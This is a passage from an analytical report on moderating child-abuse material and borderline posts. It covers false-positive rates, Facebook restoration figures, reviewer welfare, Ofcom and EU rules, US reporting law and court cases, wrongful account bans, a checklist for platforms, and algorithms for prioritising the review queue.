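The false positive rate carries over better from one platform to another, but a platform should still measure it on its own uploads. To show that the rate is below 0.001%, the software would have to process about 300,000 innocent images without a false alarm. Platforms receive enough uploads for this test. The images should be drawn at random, because almost any classifier would do well on landscapes and restaurant meals, while a platform popular with parents will also receive many innocent photos of children in paddling pools,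 which are harder to classify.

### Facebook's restored images and posts

Judging by complaint figures, Facebook's child safety removals seem very inaccurate. According to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), users in the EU filed 55,618 complaints about removals for child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity in the first half of 2025, and Facebook restored 25,689 items after complaints, or about 46 per 100 complaints. For hateful conduct, users filed 197,216 complaints and Facebook restored 22,804 items, or about 12 per 100.

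But the 46% covers only users who complained, so it is not an error rate. The restorations amount to about 7% of Facebook's 377,837 removals in this category. Users who complain are probably even less typical here than in other categories, because a parent who has lost a holiday photograph has more reason to object than somebody who knowingly shared CSAM.

As in the other categories, some complaints and restorations concern removals from earlier periods. Meta also notes that not every restoration corrects an error. For example, a platform might restore a post because it has relaxed the rule since removing it.

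The breadth of the category could explain much of the gap with hateful conduct. As an invented example, suppose that about 250,000 of the removals were for nudity, such as bath and beach photographs, and that a fifth of those users complained and about half of them succeeded. That gives 50,000 complaints and about 25,500 restorations. Suppose the other 128,000 removals were for CSAM and exploitation, with 5,600 complaints, of which 3% succeeded. The combined restoration rate would again be about 46%, although Facebook had reversed fewer than 200 of the more serious removals. Facebook's actual rate for adult nudity was similar, at about 55 restorations per 100 complaints, which fits the idea that nudity is the difficult part for both software and reviewers to judge.

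A much worse explanation would fit the published totals equally well. Meta could show which is right by publishing separate figures for CSAM, other exploitation and nudity, and by disclosing how many of the restored items its software had removed without human review. It should also say how many of the 25,689 restorations involved a user it had already banned or reported, because restoring the content would not undo the ban or the report.

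### The cost to reviewers

A person must look at each new image that a platform sends for review, and repeated viewing of abuse can cause intrusive memories, poor sleep and lasting distress. Meta and Microsoft both accept that there is a risk. Meta says its contracts with outside vendors require psychological support, and that help is available at all hours. Microsoft gives extra training to specialised teams for child sexual exploitation, and lists counselling and "well-being options in our moderator tooling" among its measures. These descriptions cover the support available to reviewers, but not how many reviewers become ill or whether the support makes illness less likely.

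Counselling also doesn't change how many abuse images each reviewer sees, which depends on how the platform designs the review. In the base-rate example, 200 reviewers with the weaker classifier would see 900 abuse images between them, or four or five each per shift. With the better classifier, four reviewers would see the same 900 images, about 225 each. The change removes almost 99,000 reviews a day but makes the remaining jobs far worse. A limit on working hours would not account for the increase in images per reviewer, so the platform should limit the number of abuse images each person sees.

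A limit of 50 images a day per reviewer would require 18 people, each spending about a fifth of a shift on this queue and the rest on other work. This rotation spreads the exposure without reducing the total. If most people can cope with a few dozen images but not with hundreds, 18 people seeing 50 each is much better than four seeing 225. But if a single image can do lasting damage, rotation puts more people at risk. Some reviewers may also prefer to specialise, and a constantly changing team will probably make more mistakes.

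Protecting users from mistakes can conflict with protecting reviewers. Having two people judge every image makes wrongful reports less likely, but it raises the number of times reviewers see abuse from 900 to at least 1,800 a day. A platform could reasonably require a second reviewer only for images that could lead to a ban or a report, and let one person decide whether an image comes off hold.

Blurring works best on false alarms, because a reviewer can recognise a plate of food through a heavy blur and dismiss it. The reviewer then only needs to sharpen the remaining images, but those are the worst ones, and judging whether someone is 15 or 20 requires the details that the blur hides. Greyscale removes colour but keeps outlines, so it may make an image less vivid without making it much harder to judge. Reviewers can check a video as still frames with the sound off, and turn the sound on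 only if the decision depends on it.

These measures could also cause more mistakes. If blurring raised the share of violations that reviewers miss from 2% to 4%, another 18 abuse images would go back up each day in the example. A platform could test for this effect by giving randomly chosen reviewers a tool that blurs by default and comparing their accuracy, speed and health with their colleagues' over several months. A week would be enough to measure accuracy, but distress may take much longer to appear.

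The most effective way to protect reviewers is to avoid showing them the image. Meta (2026) describes "repetitive reviews of graphic content" as work better suited to technology. This is hard to dispute for copies of known CSAM, because reviewing the same picture again reveals nothing new. Grouping similar images would extend the benefit to new material. If the 900 violations in a day's queue consist of 300 pictures and their copies, reviewers need to see only 300. Facebook already handles legal notices similarly, applying a person's original decision to duplicate submissions. Platforms can also add each confirmed image to a hash list, which prevents many later reviews.

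The argument is weaker for new images, because reviewing them is not repetitive and is done specifically to get a person's judgement. Meta reports that in early tests its newer AI systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and cut mistakes by more than 60%. This is encouraging, but it is Meta's own result for a different kind of content, and a system that makes fewer mistakes overall might still make serious errors about age. Meta also saves money when software replaces reviewers, which is a reason for a little caution when it cites their welfare as the motive. Even with a very good system, people would still have to view some images to label training examples and check a sample of its decisions.

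### What Ofcom asks for

Ofcom's approach to known CSAM is closer to an audit than to review before action. Its draft code asks services with a high risk of image-based CSAM to use perceptual hash matching if they have more than 700,000 monthly UK users or if they store or share files. Large services should also use it if their risk is at least medium. These services should scan new images before users can see them, or as soon as practicable afterwards, and take down CSAM swiftly. Human moderators should review "an appropriate proportion" of the detected content, but the draft gives no number and does not require a person to look at each match before removal.

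The proportion of matches a service reviews should depend on how accurate the matching is, as shown by its own tests, its reviewers' findings and its users' complaints. Services should also consider how important it is to avoid reporting false positives to the National Crime Agency, which handles serious crime in the UK, or to foreign agencies. They have to record the proportion they intend to review and their reasons, and count the reviews and false positives. At least every six months, they should check whether the software still strikes the right balance between precision and recall.

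This is a sensible way to regulate hash matching, because it puts more reviewers where the software is less reliable. But "an appropriate proportion" could mean reviewing half of all matches on one service and one in 10,000 on another, even if both have reasonable written policies.

The draft tells services to prioritise reviewing matches that are more likely to be false positives. This helps them find mistakes, but it makes the required statistics a poor estimate of how common mistakes are across all matches. If a service has 200,000 matches, reviews the 2,000 least certain ones and finds 100 errors, it will record an error rate of 5%. If it then reviews a random 2,000 and finds four errors, the estimated rate for all matches is about 0.2%. A service that reviews only doubtful matches will also appear to make more errors than one that reviews only obvious ones, so Ofcom should ask for a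 separate random sample.

Under the draft code, services deciding which appeals to handle first should consider how serious the action against the user was, whether software made the decision, and how often that kind of decision has been wrong. After a successful appeal, they should, where possible, stop the software from taking down the same content again.

These measures cover content that users share publicly, so they exclude most grooming in private messages. Even so, Ofcom says that several file-sharing services deployed perceptual hash matching after it took enforcement action.

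Ofcom announced stricter rules on 16 November 2026 in *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026). The rules extend hash matching to more services, including pornography sites, and require platforms to ban users who generate, upload or share CSAM. Ofcom expects them to take effect from early 2027 if Parliament approves, according to Cyprus Mail's *UK regulator orders tougher action on child abuse material* (2026). Some services will also have to use automated tools to find CSAM that is not on any hash list. LBC's *Users who generate, upload or share child sexual abuse material* reports that these services include all file-sharing services and the largest social media platforms.

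In its 2025 proposals, Ofcom wanted some services to assess such tools and use them where they were available and effective. It now plans to consult in 2027 on directing certain services to use particular technologies, according to Society for Computers & Law. Any such direction ought to specify a false positive rate and the amount of human review required. With hash matching, it is defensible for people to review a low "appropriate proportion" of detected content because a person has already judged the original image. Nobody has judged unknown material, so people should review close to all of it before it is permanently removed. If Ofcom required a tool with a false positive rate of 0.1%, a platform with 100 million uploads a day would need 200 reviewers working each day, or it would have to let software delete about 100,000 innocent pictures a day.

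## Reporting users and banning accounts in child safety cases

When software deletes a copy of a known abuse image, it relies on a judgement somebody has already made about the file, but nobody has yet assessed the user. A match identifies the file but doesn't show how it got into the account. The user may trade such images, or may belong to a group chat where a stranger posted one and the phone saved it automatically. A hacker may have taken over the account, or a frightened teenager may have forwarded a picture to ask a friend what to do. Deleting the file is right in all four cases, but a permanent ban is right only in the first.

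Bans and reports are also hard to undo. Someone who loses an account may lose an email address, years of family photographs and the page that brings in customers. A report can lead the police to search a home and take every phone and computer in it, and social workers may question a parent. Even if the police find nothing and close the case, the family will have lived under suspicion for months.

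Some cases need a very quick decision because waiting for a reviewer could leave a child with an abuser. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, the centre escalated more than 53,000 reports (about one in 400) to the police that year as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger. Software can immediately lock an account or block contact with a child and move the case to the front of the queue, so that a person can decide on the report and the permanent ban within minutes.

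### From the platform to the police

The US procedure affects users worldwide because the largest platforms are American and also report users in other countries. In 2025, 77% of CyberTips concerned uploads by users outside the United States.

A federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 2258A, requires a company that knows about apparent CSAM to report it as soon as reasonably possible. Since 2024 the duty has also covered online enticement of children and child sex trafficking. "Apparent" is a much lower standard than proof, so a company can be right to report a picture that turns out to be innocent. The statute does not require companies to search for abuse. A very large company that knowingly and wilfully fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000, or up to $1 million for repeat failures.

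The company sends its report to NCMEC as a CyberTip. It largely decides what the report contains, which can include the file, the username, the email address, the time of upload and the user's IP address. For each file, the form has a field for whether the company viewed the entire contents. The company must keep the reported material for a year so that the police can request it.

NCMEC's staff and software then work out where the offence probably took place and how urgent the report is. Reports about users in the United States usually go to a regional Internet Crimes Against Children task force, and reports about users elsewhere go to the police in those countries. Investigators typically get the subscriber's name from the internet provider, then ask a judge for a warrant to search the account and perhaps the home. They can drop the case at any of these points, but the user may already have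 lost the account.

### When nobody at the company has opened the file

The field that records whether the company viewed the file can determine how quickly the police may look at it. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. If an employee has opened a file, the police can generally open it without a warrant, because they are only repeating a private search. American courts disagree about whether the police may do the same when only software has examined the file.

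Five federal appeal courts have ruled on cases in which software matched a file to known CSAM:

| Case | What happened | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| *Ackerman* (Tenth Circuit, 2016) | AOL's software matched one of four email attachments, and NCMEC opened the email and all four | NCMEC acted as part of the government or as its agent, and its search went further than AOL's |
| *Reddick* (Fifth Circuit, 2018) | Microsoft's software matched files in cloud storage, and a detective opened them | No warrant necessary |
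| *Miller* (Sixth Circuit, 2020) | Google's software matched two email attachments, and a detective opened them | No warrant necessary |
| *Wilson* (Ninth Circuit, 2021) | Google's software matched four email attachments, and an agent opened them | Warrant necessary; the court overturned the conviction |
| *Maher* (Second Circuit, 2024) | Google's software matched a file, and the police opened it | Warrant necessary, but the evidence stood because the police had acted in good faith |

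The courts disagree about what the police learn by opening the file. In *Miller*, the court reasoned that because a Google employee had already seen an identical picture, the match made it virtually certain what the detective would find. In *Wilson*, the court replied that Google's report gave only a category of abuse, so the agent learned what the pictures showed by opening them. It also held that an employee did not search Wilson's email by viewing another user's copy.

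The *Miller* argument is quite persuasive for exact copies. It is weaker for perceptual matches, which are occasionally different pictures, and very weak for a new image that a classifier has flagged, because nobody at the company has seen that image or an identical one. A reviewer therefore helps the police more by opening a new image than by opening a known copy.

Prosecutors can sometimes lose the argument about the warrant and still keep the conviction. In 2020 the Tenth Circuit upheld Ackerman's conviction because NCMEC had acted in good faith. A California appeal court upheld Wilson's state conviction, which rested on the same discovery, a year before the Ninth Circuit threw out his federal one. But police who know about these rulings can't keep relying on good faith, so investigators on the west coast or in New York should expect to need a warrant for an unopened file.

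The Decoder's *AI-generated child abuse reports delay investigations*, which draws on reporting by the Guardian, says getting a warrant delays investigations by days or weeks, during which evidence may disappear. Automatically generated reports also often lack the details investigators need to get the warrant.

Congress could not easily solve this by ordering companies to open every file, because an employee who searches on the government's orders may count as a government agent and so need a warrant too. Human review before a CyberTip is therefore largely up to each company.

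A company can limit its reviewers' distress by having them open only one file per report. In 2025 companies sent about 21.2 million reports containing 61.8 million files, or nearly three files each, so this would cut viewings by about two-thirds. If a reviewer opens the clearest file and confirms that it shows abuse, the police can use it to get a warrant for the rest. The reviewer must mark the other files as unviewed, because *Ackerman* suggests that opening one attachment does not entitle anyone else to open the others. Seeing a heavily blurred picture or the first ten seconds of a video shouldn't count as viewing the entire file either.

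### Millions of reports, many of little use

NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, of which only about 170,000 came from the public. Fight the New Drug, a campaign group, gives totals of 36.2 million for 2023 and 20.5 million for 2024. Companies had started to bundle reports about the same viral content, so the 43% fall does not mean that abuse declined by that much, and the totals do not show the number of offenders.

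Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent 2.6 million CyberTips in the last quarter of 2025, up from Meta's count of over 2 million the quarter before. Reports about inappropriate interactions with children grew slightly faster than the total, from over 486,000 to over 660,000.

Meta would need about 270 people on shift every day to review all of these reports, assuming one minute for each of the 2 million reports about shared images and videos and 15 minutes to read the conversation behind each of the 660,000 others. That is feasible for a company with thousands of reviewers. Limiting their exposure to abuse material is harder. The image and video reports would take only 45 people, but each would view more than 480 abuse files a day. With a limit of 50 files a day per person, Meta would have to spread that work over about 435 people.

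Many reports are of little use to the police. In 2025, more than 10% of industry reports, or over 2 million, did not contain enough information for NCMEC to tell where the offence took place. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) says that 1.1 million reports from Amazon AI Services contained no actionable information. These reports concerned possible CSAM in AI training datasets, so even a careful reviewer might have had no user to identify.

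NCMEC also names 12 companies that left out the location in more than half of their reports, including Amazon AI Services, Character Technologies, Grindr, X.AI and Zoom. Amazon, Grindr and X.AI improved considerably in early 2026. Investigators have a different complaint about reports from Meta, which is not on the list.

Newser's *US Child Abuse Investigators* (2026) describes testimony in New Mexico from officers of the Internet Crimes Against Children task forces, who said that Meta's automated tools were flooding them with "junk". Some tips came without the image, video or text at issue, and others described nothing illegal. Officers suspected that Meta was overreporting to avoid penalties.

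Companies may well have an incentive to over-report. A company risks a fine if it fails to report, but generally not if it sends a useless report in good faith, which the police then have to read. If an investigator needs 20 minutes to dismiss a tip, 1,000 bad tips a month occupy two people full-time. The wider reporting duty probably adds to the problem because it covers enticement, which often consists of words that only make sense in context. NCMEC received 1.4 million reports of online enticement in 2025, 158% more than the year before.

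Meta promises in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) to keep people in charge of informing law enforcement "when required by law", but this doesn't address the complaint about useless tips. A person might approve a report without adding the missing conversation, and Meta might send reports that the law does not require. It would help to know how many of the 2.6 million CyberTips had the viewed-files field marked "yes".

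Investigators had similar problems before the latest AI systems. *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, a 2024 study from the Stanford Internet Observatory, draws on interviews with 66 people, including police officers and staff at platforms and NCMEC. Officers found it hard to tell which of two similar reports would lead them to a child being abused. The researchers blamed this partly on platforms that left important fields in their reports empty, and partly on reports of memes, which people often share as a joke or in outrage. Some memes meet the legal definition of CSAM, but when a reviewer marks one as a probable meme, police can turn to more urgent cases.

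A human check before reporting adds little if the reviewer only confirms that the software had a reason to flag something. The reviewer should also check whether someone reading only the report could understand what the user seems to have done. Platforms could measure this by having former investigators read a random sample of their CyberTips each month, without access to the platform's records, and count how many they could act on.

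### The EU's rule on human confirmation

The EU does require a person to confirm suspected grooming and new child abuse material before a company reports them. This was one of the conditions of Regulation 2021/1232, a temporary exemption adopted in 2021 for messaging and webmail services that chose to look for child abuse. Without the exemption, EU privacy rules for electronic communications would prevent these services from scanning private messages.

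That regulation expired on 3 April 2026, after the EU's institutions failed to agree on an extension in time. The consequences could have been large, since NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* notes that reports concerning the EU fell by about 58% when the privacy rules first applied without an exemption, from December 2020.

The Council of the EU adopted a replacement on 23 July 2026 (*Voting result*, 2026). *EU reinstates temporary rules allowing online child abuse detection* (Bicer, 2026) reports that the replacement is meant to remain in force until 3 April 2028. The Brussels Times' *EU approves temporary law for online platforms to resume child abuse detection* reports that it was due to take effect three days after official publication and that it excludes services with end-to-end encryption.

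The new regulation, set out in the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026), keeps the condition about human confirmation. A company may not report material "not previously identified" as CSAM, or solicitation of a child, to the police or to an organisation such as NCMEC "without prior human confirmation". It may report a copy of known CSAM without this step.

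Exempting known copies from human review makes sense for judging the file itself, since NCMEC's analysts check a file at least three times before adding it to the hash list they share with companies. But a match with the list doesn't show how the file reached the user. Someone whose phone saved an image from a group chat could still be reported automatically.

The rule also applies only to reports. The regulation is looser on account bans, requiring human oversight and, "where necessary", human intervention. A company could therefore comply with this condition while its software bans the user and a person reviews only the report, although the GDPR's limits on automated decisions may restrict that. The regulation covers only private communications, so it does not apply to public posts.

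If a company removes a user's content or blocks their account, it must tell them how to complain to the company and to a supervisory authority, and that they have a right to go to court. Companies must also publish the number of false positives for each technology, how many users complained, and the outcomes of those complaints. Researchers could compare errors in bans with errors in CyberTips if companies reported them separately, but the regulation does not require this.

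The temporary rules may become permanent. Negotiations on a long-term law have gone on since 2022, and Mondaq's *Chat Control* reports that in October 2025 the Danish presidency of the Council proposed dropping compulsory scanning and making the voluntary arrangement permanent.

### The father whose photographs a reviewer did see

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco noticed that his toddler's genitals were swollen. A nurse asked for photographs before a video consultation, so he took some with his phone, which copied them to his Google account. The doctor prescribed antibiotics. Two days after he took the photographs, Google disabled his account. He lost his email, contacts and photographs, as well as his phone number, because Google was also his phone company.

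*A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor*, by Kashmir Hill in the New York Times in August 2022, describes a father whom Google reported over such photos. Google's software flagged the pictures, and a human reviewer looked at them before the company reported him. The police obtained warrants for his Google account and internet records, examined everything and concluded that no crime had occurred. He learned of the investigation in December 2021 and then sent Google the police report, but the company still refused to restore his account.

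Requiring human review before a report would have changed nothing here, because a person did review the pictures. Google told Hill that paediatricians had trained its reviewers, who had not noticed a rash or redness. The reviewer did not know that a nurse had asked for the pictures and probably had no way to find out, because his wife had sent them through the clinic's own messaging system.

Adding a second reviewer might not have helped much. In an invented example, software flags 1,000 innocent family photographs in a month, and a reviewer who sees only the pictures recognises 900 of them as innocent. A second reviewer who judges the other 100 from the same pictures will probably repeat most of the mistakes, say 80. But if the first reviewer can also see when each photograph was taken, whether the phone uploaded it automatically and whether anyone else received it, perhaps only 30 innocent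 photographs go to the police. Giving one reviewer more information can therefore prevent more mistakes than adding a second reviewer.

More information can also mislead a reviewer. After the first flag, Google looked through the rest of the father's account and found a video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman, which it also considered a problem. He couldn't remember the video but thought it sounded like an ordinary family moment. A reviewer who already suspects someone may read guilt into harmless material, and nearly every parent's phone contains something that looks odd out of context. It would be safer for reviewers to start with the flagged file's immediate context, such as other pictures from that day, and to search more widely only if the flagged file is probably illegal.

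Google's report is easier to defend than its ban. The law requires companies to report apparent abuse, and a reviewer who sees only a close-up of a child's genitals may reasonably decide that it qualifies. A company also can't ask the suspect for an explanation first, because a real offender would delete the evidence. These reasons no longer applied ten months later, when the police had seen far more than the reviewer and found no crime. Google had that information by then and should have reviewed the case again.

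### The Instagram and Facebook bans of 2025

In July 2025 the BBC reported on three people whom Meta had banned for allegedly breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. One man lost more than a decade of messages and photographs. Another was a student who sold his art through Instagram. Meta restored all three accounts after the BBC contacted its press office. More than 100 other people told the BBC that Meta had wrongly banned them too, though not all for child exploitation. Over 27,000 people had signed a petition about the company's bans and appeals.

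The three users had already appealed without success. The press inquiry gave Meta a reason to look harder but probably added little evidence about what the users had posted, so Meta could most likely have corrected the mistakes at the first appeal. In the Google case, by contrast, the reviewer lacked a fact that only the family and the clinic knew.

It is unclear whether a person looked at these accounts before the bans or during the appeals. Meta said it used both people and technology to find accounts that broke its rules, and that it was not aware of a rise in wrongful suspensions. If software made the decisions alone, a person reviewing the appeals should have caught the errors. If people did reject the appeals, they may have seen too little of each case or had too little time to do more than repeat the software's conclusion.

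Three cases that journalists chose because they looked wrong can't show how often Meta makes such mistakes. Meta's published figures don't show this either, since they combine bans for child exploitation with bans for other reasons. Meta has said that its Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews some of its decisions, will for the first time examine the company's approach to disabling accounts. The Board could ask for the number of bans for child exploitation, the share that a person decided, and the share that Meta later reversed.

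It would also be useful to know what happened to any CyberTips about the three users. A platform can easily restore an account, but the report stays with NCMEC and the police unless somebody sends a correction. The BBC's cases became public because the users knew they had been banned. Someone a company wrongly reported but did not ban might never find out.

### A checklist for platforms

A platform can use the following list for any case in which it may report a user or permanently ban one for child exploitation.

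Before deciding, the reviewer sees:

- the file itself, unblurred if the decision depends on detail, with a note of whether it matched a known file or a classifier flagged it, but without the classifier's score, which might sway the reviewer;
- how the file reached the account (by upload, automatic backup or a message from someone else), when, and who else received it;
- the pictures or messages immediately before and after it, and in a grooming case the whole conversation and both users' likely ages;
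- any sign that somebody else was using the account, such as a first login from another country an hour earlier.

A second person judges the case separately when:

- the file is new and the decision depends on someone's age or on the purpose of the picture;
- the only evidence is a conversation;
- the first reviewer wants a permanent ban, unless the user has clearly shared known CSAM on purpose;
- the first reviewer is unsure, or has taken only a few seconds.

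If a child may be in immediate danger, the first reviewer sends the report and the second checks it afterwards. If the two disagree about a ban, the account stays locked until a senior reviewer decides. A US company shouldn't treat disagreement as a reason not to report, because the material may still be apparent CSAM. The company can state the doubt in the CyberTip, which helps the police decide how urgent the case is.

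The platform records:

- which files a person opened in full, and which only software examined;
- what the reviewer saw in each opened file, in a sentence or two that a police officer could use;
- separately, whether the material seems illegal, whether it breaks the platform's own rules, and what suggests that the user acted on purpose;
- who made each decision, how long it took, and whether the second reviewer agreed.

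When a user appeals a ban:

- The notice names the rule and explains how to appeal, unless the police have asked the platform to wait because a warning would endanger a child or an investigation.
- Someone who took no part in the ban decides the appeal, sees the whole record, and can accept new evidence such as a letter from a doctor.
- The platform sets a deadline, and meanwhile lets the user retrieve contacts and other material that is plainly harmless.
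- A police decision to close the case triggers a new review. A finding that no crime took place should normally restore the account, but a case that the police closed for lack of staff proves very little.
- The platform keeps the evidence long enough for the appeal. The EU's temporary rules set a maximum of 12 months from detection, and the father in San Francisco needed about ten just to learn that the police had investigated him.
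- If the appeal succeeds, the platform also restores linked accounts, removes any wrong entry from its hash lists and sends NCMEC a correction that identifies the original CyberTip.

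## Having people decide borderline cases and appeals

Outside child safety, reviewers spend most of their time on posts that software cannot settle and on decisions that users contest. Sending these to a person makes sense only if the person is likely to judge them more accurately than the software. That is true of many borderline posts, but others fall into a gap in the rule itself, where two careful reviewers can reach opposite answers without either making a mistake.

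### Unsure software or an unclear rule

Suppose software flags a photo of a large knife captioned "ready for Saturday". Almost any trained reviewer would open the profile, see that it belongs to a caterer and clear the post within seconds.

Suppose the rules forbid comparing people to vermin because of their nationality, and a user calls the travelling fans of a foreign football club rats. One reviewer might read this as an attack on a nationality and another as an insult to a football club. Neither has missed anything, and only the people who write the rule can say which reading they meant.

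Adding reviewers helps a lot with posts like the knife one, but hardly at all with posts like the rats one. If one reviewer gets 5% of posts like the knife one wrong, a majority of three gets about 0.7% wrong, assuming their mistakes are independent. If 60% of reviewers would remove the rats post, two identical copies get different outcomes 48% of the time with one reviewer each. Using three reviewers for each copy triples the cost of review but only lowers that figure to 46%, still close to the 50% that coin tosses would give.

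A platform can distinguish reviewers' slips from an unclear rule by having two people judge the same posts without seeing each other's answers and counting how often they disagree. Reviewers who are each wrong 5% of the time disagree on 9.5% of posts, while reviewers who split 60–40 over what a rule means disagree on 48%. A single disagreement is weak evidence of an unclear rule because slips are common. If one post in ten falls under an unclear rule, only 36% of all disagreements come from those posts. Counting disagreements separately for each clause gives much stronger evidence. Among 200 posts under one clause, slips alone would cause about 19 disagreements and an unclear rule about 96.

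Other causes of disagreement need to be ruled out. A reviewer who disagrees with everybody needs training, and a clause that causes trouble in only one language may have a bad translation. The two reviewers can also compare notes with the rule in front of them. If one says "I missed the caption", the disagreement was a slip, but if they point to different sentences of the rule, more discussion between them won't settle it.

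Policy staff can't settle every disagreement between reviewers, since double-reviewing 2,000 posts a day would produce 190 disagreements from slips alone. The platform should probably send them a policy clause once reviewers disagree on more than a quarter of at least 100 posts judged under it. It should probably send them a single post if the post is spreading quickly and its two reviewers still disagree after comparing notes. The policy staff's answer should become a written example for reviewers and the software, and someone should re-check recent decisions under the clause. Until they answer, the platform should treat all such posts the same way, even if the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

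### Two thousand posts a day that nobody reaches

If 12,000 posts reach the review queue every day and reviewers can handle 10,000, the backlog grows by 2,000 a day. After 30 days, 60,000 posts are waiting, and if reviewers take the oldest first, each new post waits six days. By then most posts have had nearly all their views.

The platform therefore has to choose which posts to review. Meta's three criteria, severity, virality and likelihood of a violation, can be combined by multiplying the chance of a violation by the harm per view and the number of views still to come, then dividing by the time a review takes. Here are four invented posts, all still visible:

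| Post | Chance of violation | Harm per 1,000 views | Views to come | Minutes to review | Harm prevented per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scam | 60% | 3 | 100,000 | 1 | 180 |
| Threat against a teacher | 40% | 50 | 2,000 | 1 | 40 |
| Long video that may praise terrorists | 30% | 40 | 10,000 | 10 | 12 |
| Insult in a small group | 90% | 1 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.18 |

Ranking by likelihood alone would put the insult first. The formula may still rank the threat too low because it counts viewers, and the teacher may be the only viewer who matters. Severe categories should therefore have a fixed review deadline, however few people see the post.

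For posts the platform has already hidden, reviewers should start with those least likely to violate the rules, the reverse of the order for visible posts. Reviewing a hidden post does good only if the post is innocent, so one with a 50% chance of violating should come before one with a 95% chance. If a platform ranks hidden posts the same way as visible ones, the people whose posts were most likely hidden by mistake will wait longest.

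Who reported a post can be good evidence of how likely it is to warrant action. In the first half of 2025, Facebook received 654,000 notices of illegal content from EU users, and about 19% led to a removal or restriction, according to Meta. Among notices from trusted flaggers, which are organisations that national regulators have recognised as reliable, 317 of 401 did, or 79%. (Meta left out another 339 notices from trusted flaggers because it could not tell whether they concerned Facebook or Instagram, and none of those led to action.) Yet trusted flaggers waited almost as long, with a median of 8.4 hours compared with 9.2.

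Strict ranking could also leave posts in less widely spoken languages unreviewed. A post in Maltese will rarely get 100,000 views, so English posts could outrank it every day. Separate queues for each language solve part of this problem. The platform could also reserve perhaps 500 of the 10,000 daily reviews for posts drawn at random from the whole queue, which would reveal errors in the ranking.

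Whatever order posts are reviewed in, 2,000 a day never reach a reviewer, so the default becomes the final decision. If 30% of those posts break the rules, leaving them all visible keeps 600 violations up each day, while hiding them all permanently hides 1,400 posts that break no rules, although the platform may still describe them as "under review". The platform should choose the default as carefully as a removal threshold, and record these posts as undecided.

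### Deciding which posts should join the queue

Ranking applies only to posts already waiting for review. The model by Lykouris and Weng, outlined earlier, also covers which posts should join the queue. Its software decides whether to keep or remove each new post, a choice that stands unless a reviewer reverses it, and whether to send the post for review. When a reviewer becomes free, the software picks the next post.

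The software can identify only a post's type, such as a video with certain features. Posts of the same type differ in how harmful they are, and only a human review can determine how harmful each one is. Let r be the expected loss per period under the software's best decision for that type, and ℓ the number of periods for which people view the post. Without review, the loss is r × ℓ. With a review after d periods, it is r × d, or r × ℓ if people have stopped viewing the post by then. Lykouris and Weng measure these losses against a hypothetical moderator who makes every decision correctly and immediately.

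Their algorithm, BACID, sends a post to the queue if

β × r × ℓ ≥ Q,

where Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting. They set β at 1/√(K × L), where K is the number of types and L the longest lifetime of any type. With four types and a longest lifetime of 10,000 periods, β is 1/200. A post with r = 0.5 that people view for 10,000 periods joins the queue if no more than 25 similar posts are waiting. One with r = 0.1 and a lifetime of 1,000 joins only if there are none. Free reviewers then go to the type with the largest backlog, adjusted for how fast they can review it, and take its oldest post.

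Sending every uncertain post to human reviewers fails because the wait for review grows longer than the posts' lifetimes. Lykouris and Weng prove this with an example in which one post of a single type arrives every period, and the only reviewer has a 50% chance of finishing a review in that period. Ideally, the reviewer would review half the posts immediately and prevent half the loss. If every post joins the queue, the queue grows by about one post every two periods, and soon posts are out of date before they are reviewed. Over a long enough run, the reviewer then prevents at most a third of the loss.

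The software also has to learn from the posts it sends to reviewers, because it gets no feedback on its decisions about the rest. In another of the paper's examples, half of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful, but text stays in circulation 96 times longer. The software already has good estimates for text but no data on video. An algorithm that uses the worst plausible loss for each type still gives every review to text, because mistakes on text can cause much larger losses. It therefore collects no labels for video, estimates the average harm of videos at zero and leaves them all up.

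The remedy is a second queue that holds at most one post at a time and takes priority over the main one. A post enters it when the software can't yet determine whether posts of that type are harmful or harmless on average. In a simulation of 100,000 periods with a similar mix of posts, the algorithm without this queue sent no posts of the neglected type for review, while the version with it soon identified them as mostly harmful.

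The guarantee concerns average regret, which is the extra loss per period compared with an idealised plan that has the same reviewers but knows how harmful each type tends to be and never keeps a chosen post waiting. Leaving out logarithms and smaller terms, regret grows no faster than

√(K × L) + K × L/√T

after T periods. The first part comes from congestion, and the second is the price of learning, which shrinks over time. If lifetimes become 100 times longer, the congestion part grows tenfold, while the regret of a fixed threshold can grow a hundredfold. No deterministic rule can improve on the square root.

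This is a strong result about queues, but it assumes that reviewers always find the right answer, and posts under an unclear rule don't have one. The algorithm would treat the football-fan posts as a type with very uncertain harm, which is the type it gives highest priority for human review. It would keep sending them to reviewers, who would keep splitting 60–40. A platform using such a system should leave a disputed clause out of the calculation until policy staff have settled it.

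### Letting people mark where the model is reliable

In their 2022 keyword experiment, Lai and colleagues had people decide when to trust a model, an approach they called conditional delegation. The model was trained on about 70,000 Wikipedia comments to recognise personal attacks. Half of the 240 crowdworkers worked with other Wikipedia comments and half with Reddit comments, which were unlike the training data.

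Participants searched for a word, read comments containing it and decided whether to make it a rule. A quarter of them saw only the comments, and their rules reported every comment with the chosen word. The others also saw the model's predictions, and their rules reported a comment only if it contained the word and the model classified it as toxic. Some of these participants also saw which words had influenced each prediction, and some got a list of the words the model relied on most. Everyone had to submit at least ten rules. Participants earned a bonus of 10 cents for every 100 toxic comments their rules reported, minus 10 cents for every 100 harmless ones.

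On Wikipedia comments, delegation worked better than plain keyword rules. People could use words that would not work as ordinary keywords, such as "you", because the model could distinguish an attack from a normal sentence.

The model was much weaker on Reddit, where delegation did not beat plain keyword rules. Even when it reported only comments scoring above 0.93, 58% of its reports were correct. More than half of the participants who saw its predictions chose a common swear word that people on Reddit often use harmlessly. That word was not among the top ten choices of participants who saw only the comments. The list of influential words helped people work faster, but on Reddit it made their combined rules less precise than plain keyword rules.

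The participants were not moderators and spent only about ten minutes on the task, and the model was far simpler than a current LLM. A platform today would more likely delegate by topic, language or clause than by keyword. The Reddit result is more relevant today than the method, because people can spot a model's mistakes by looking at its output.

### When reviewers see the machine's answer

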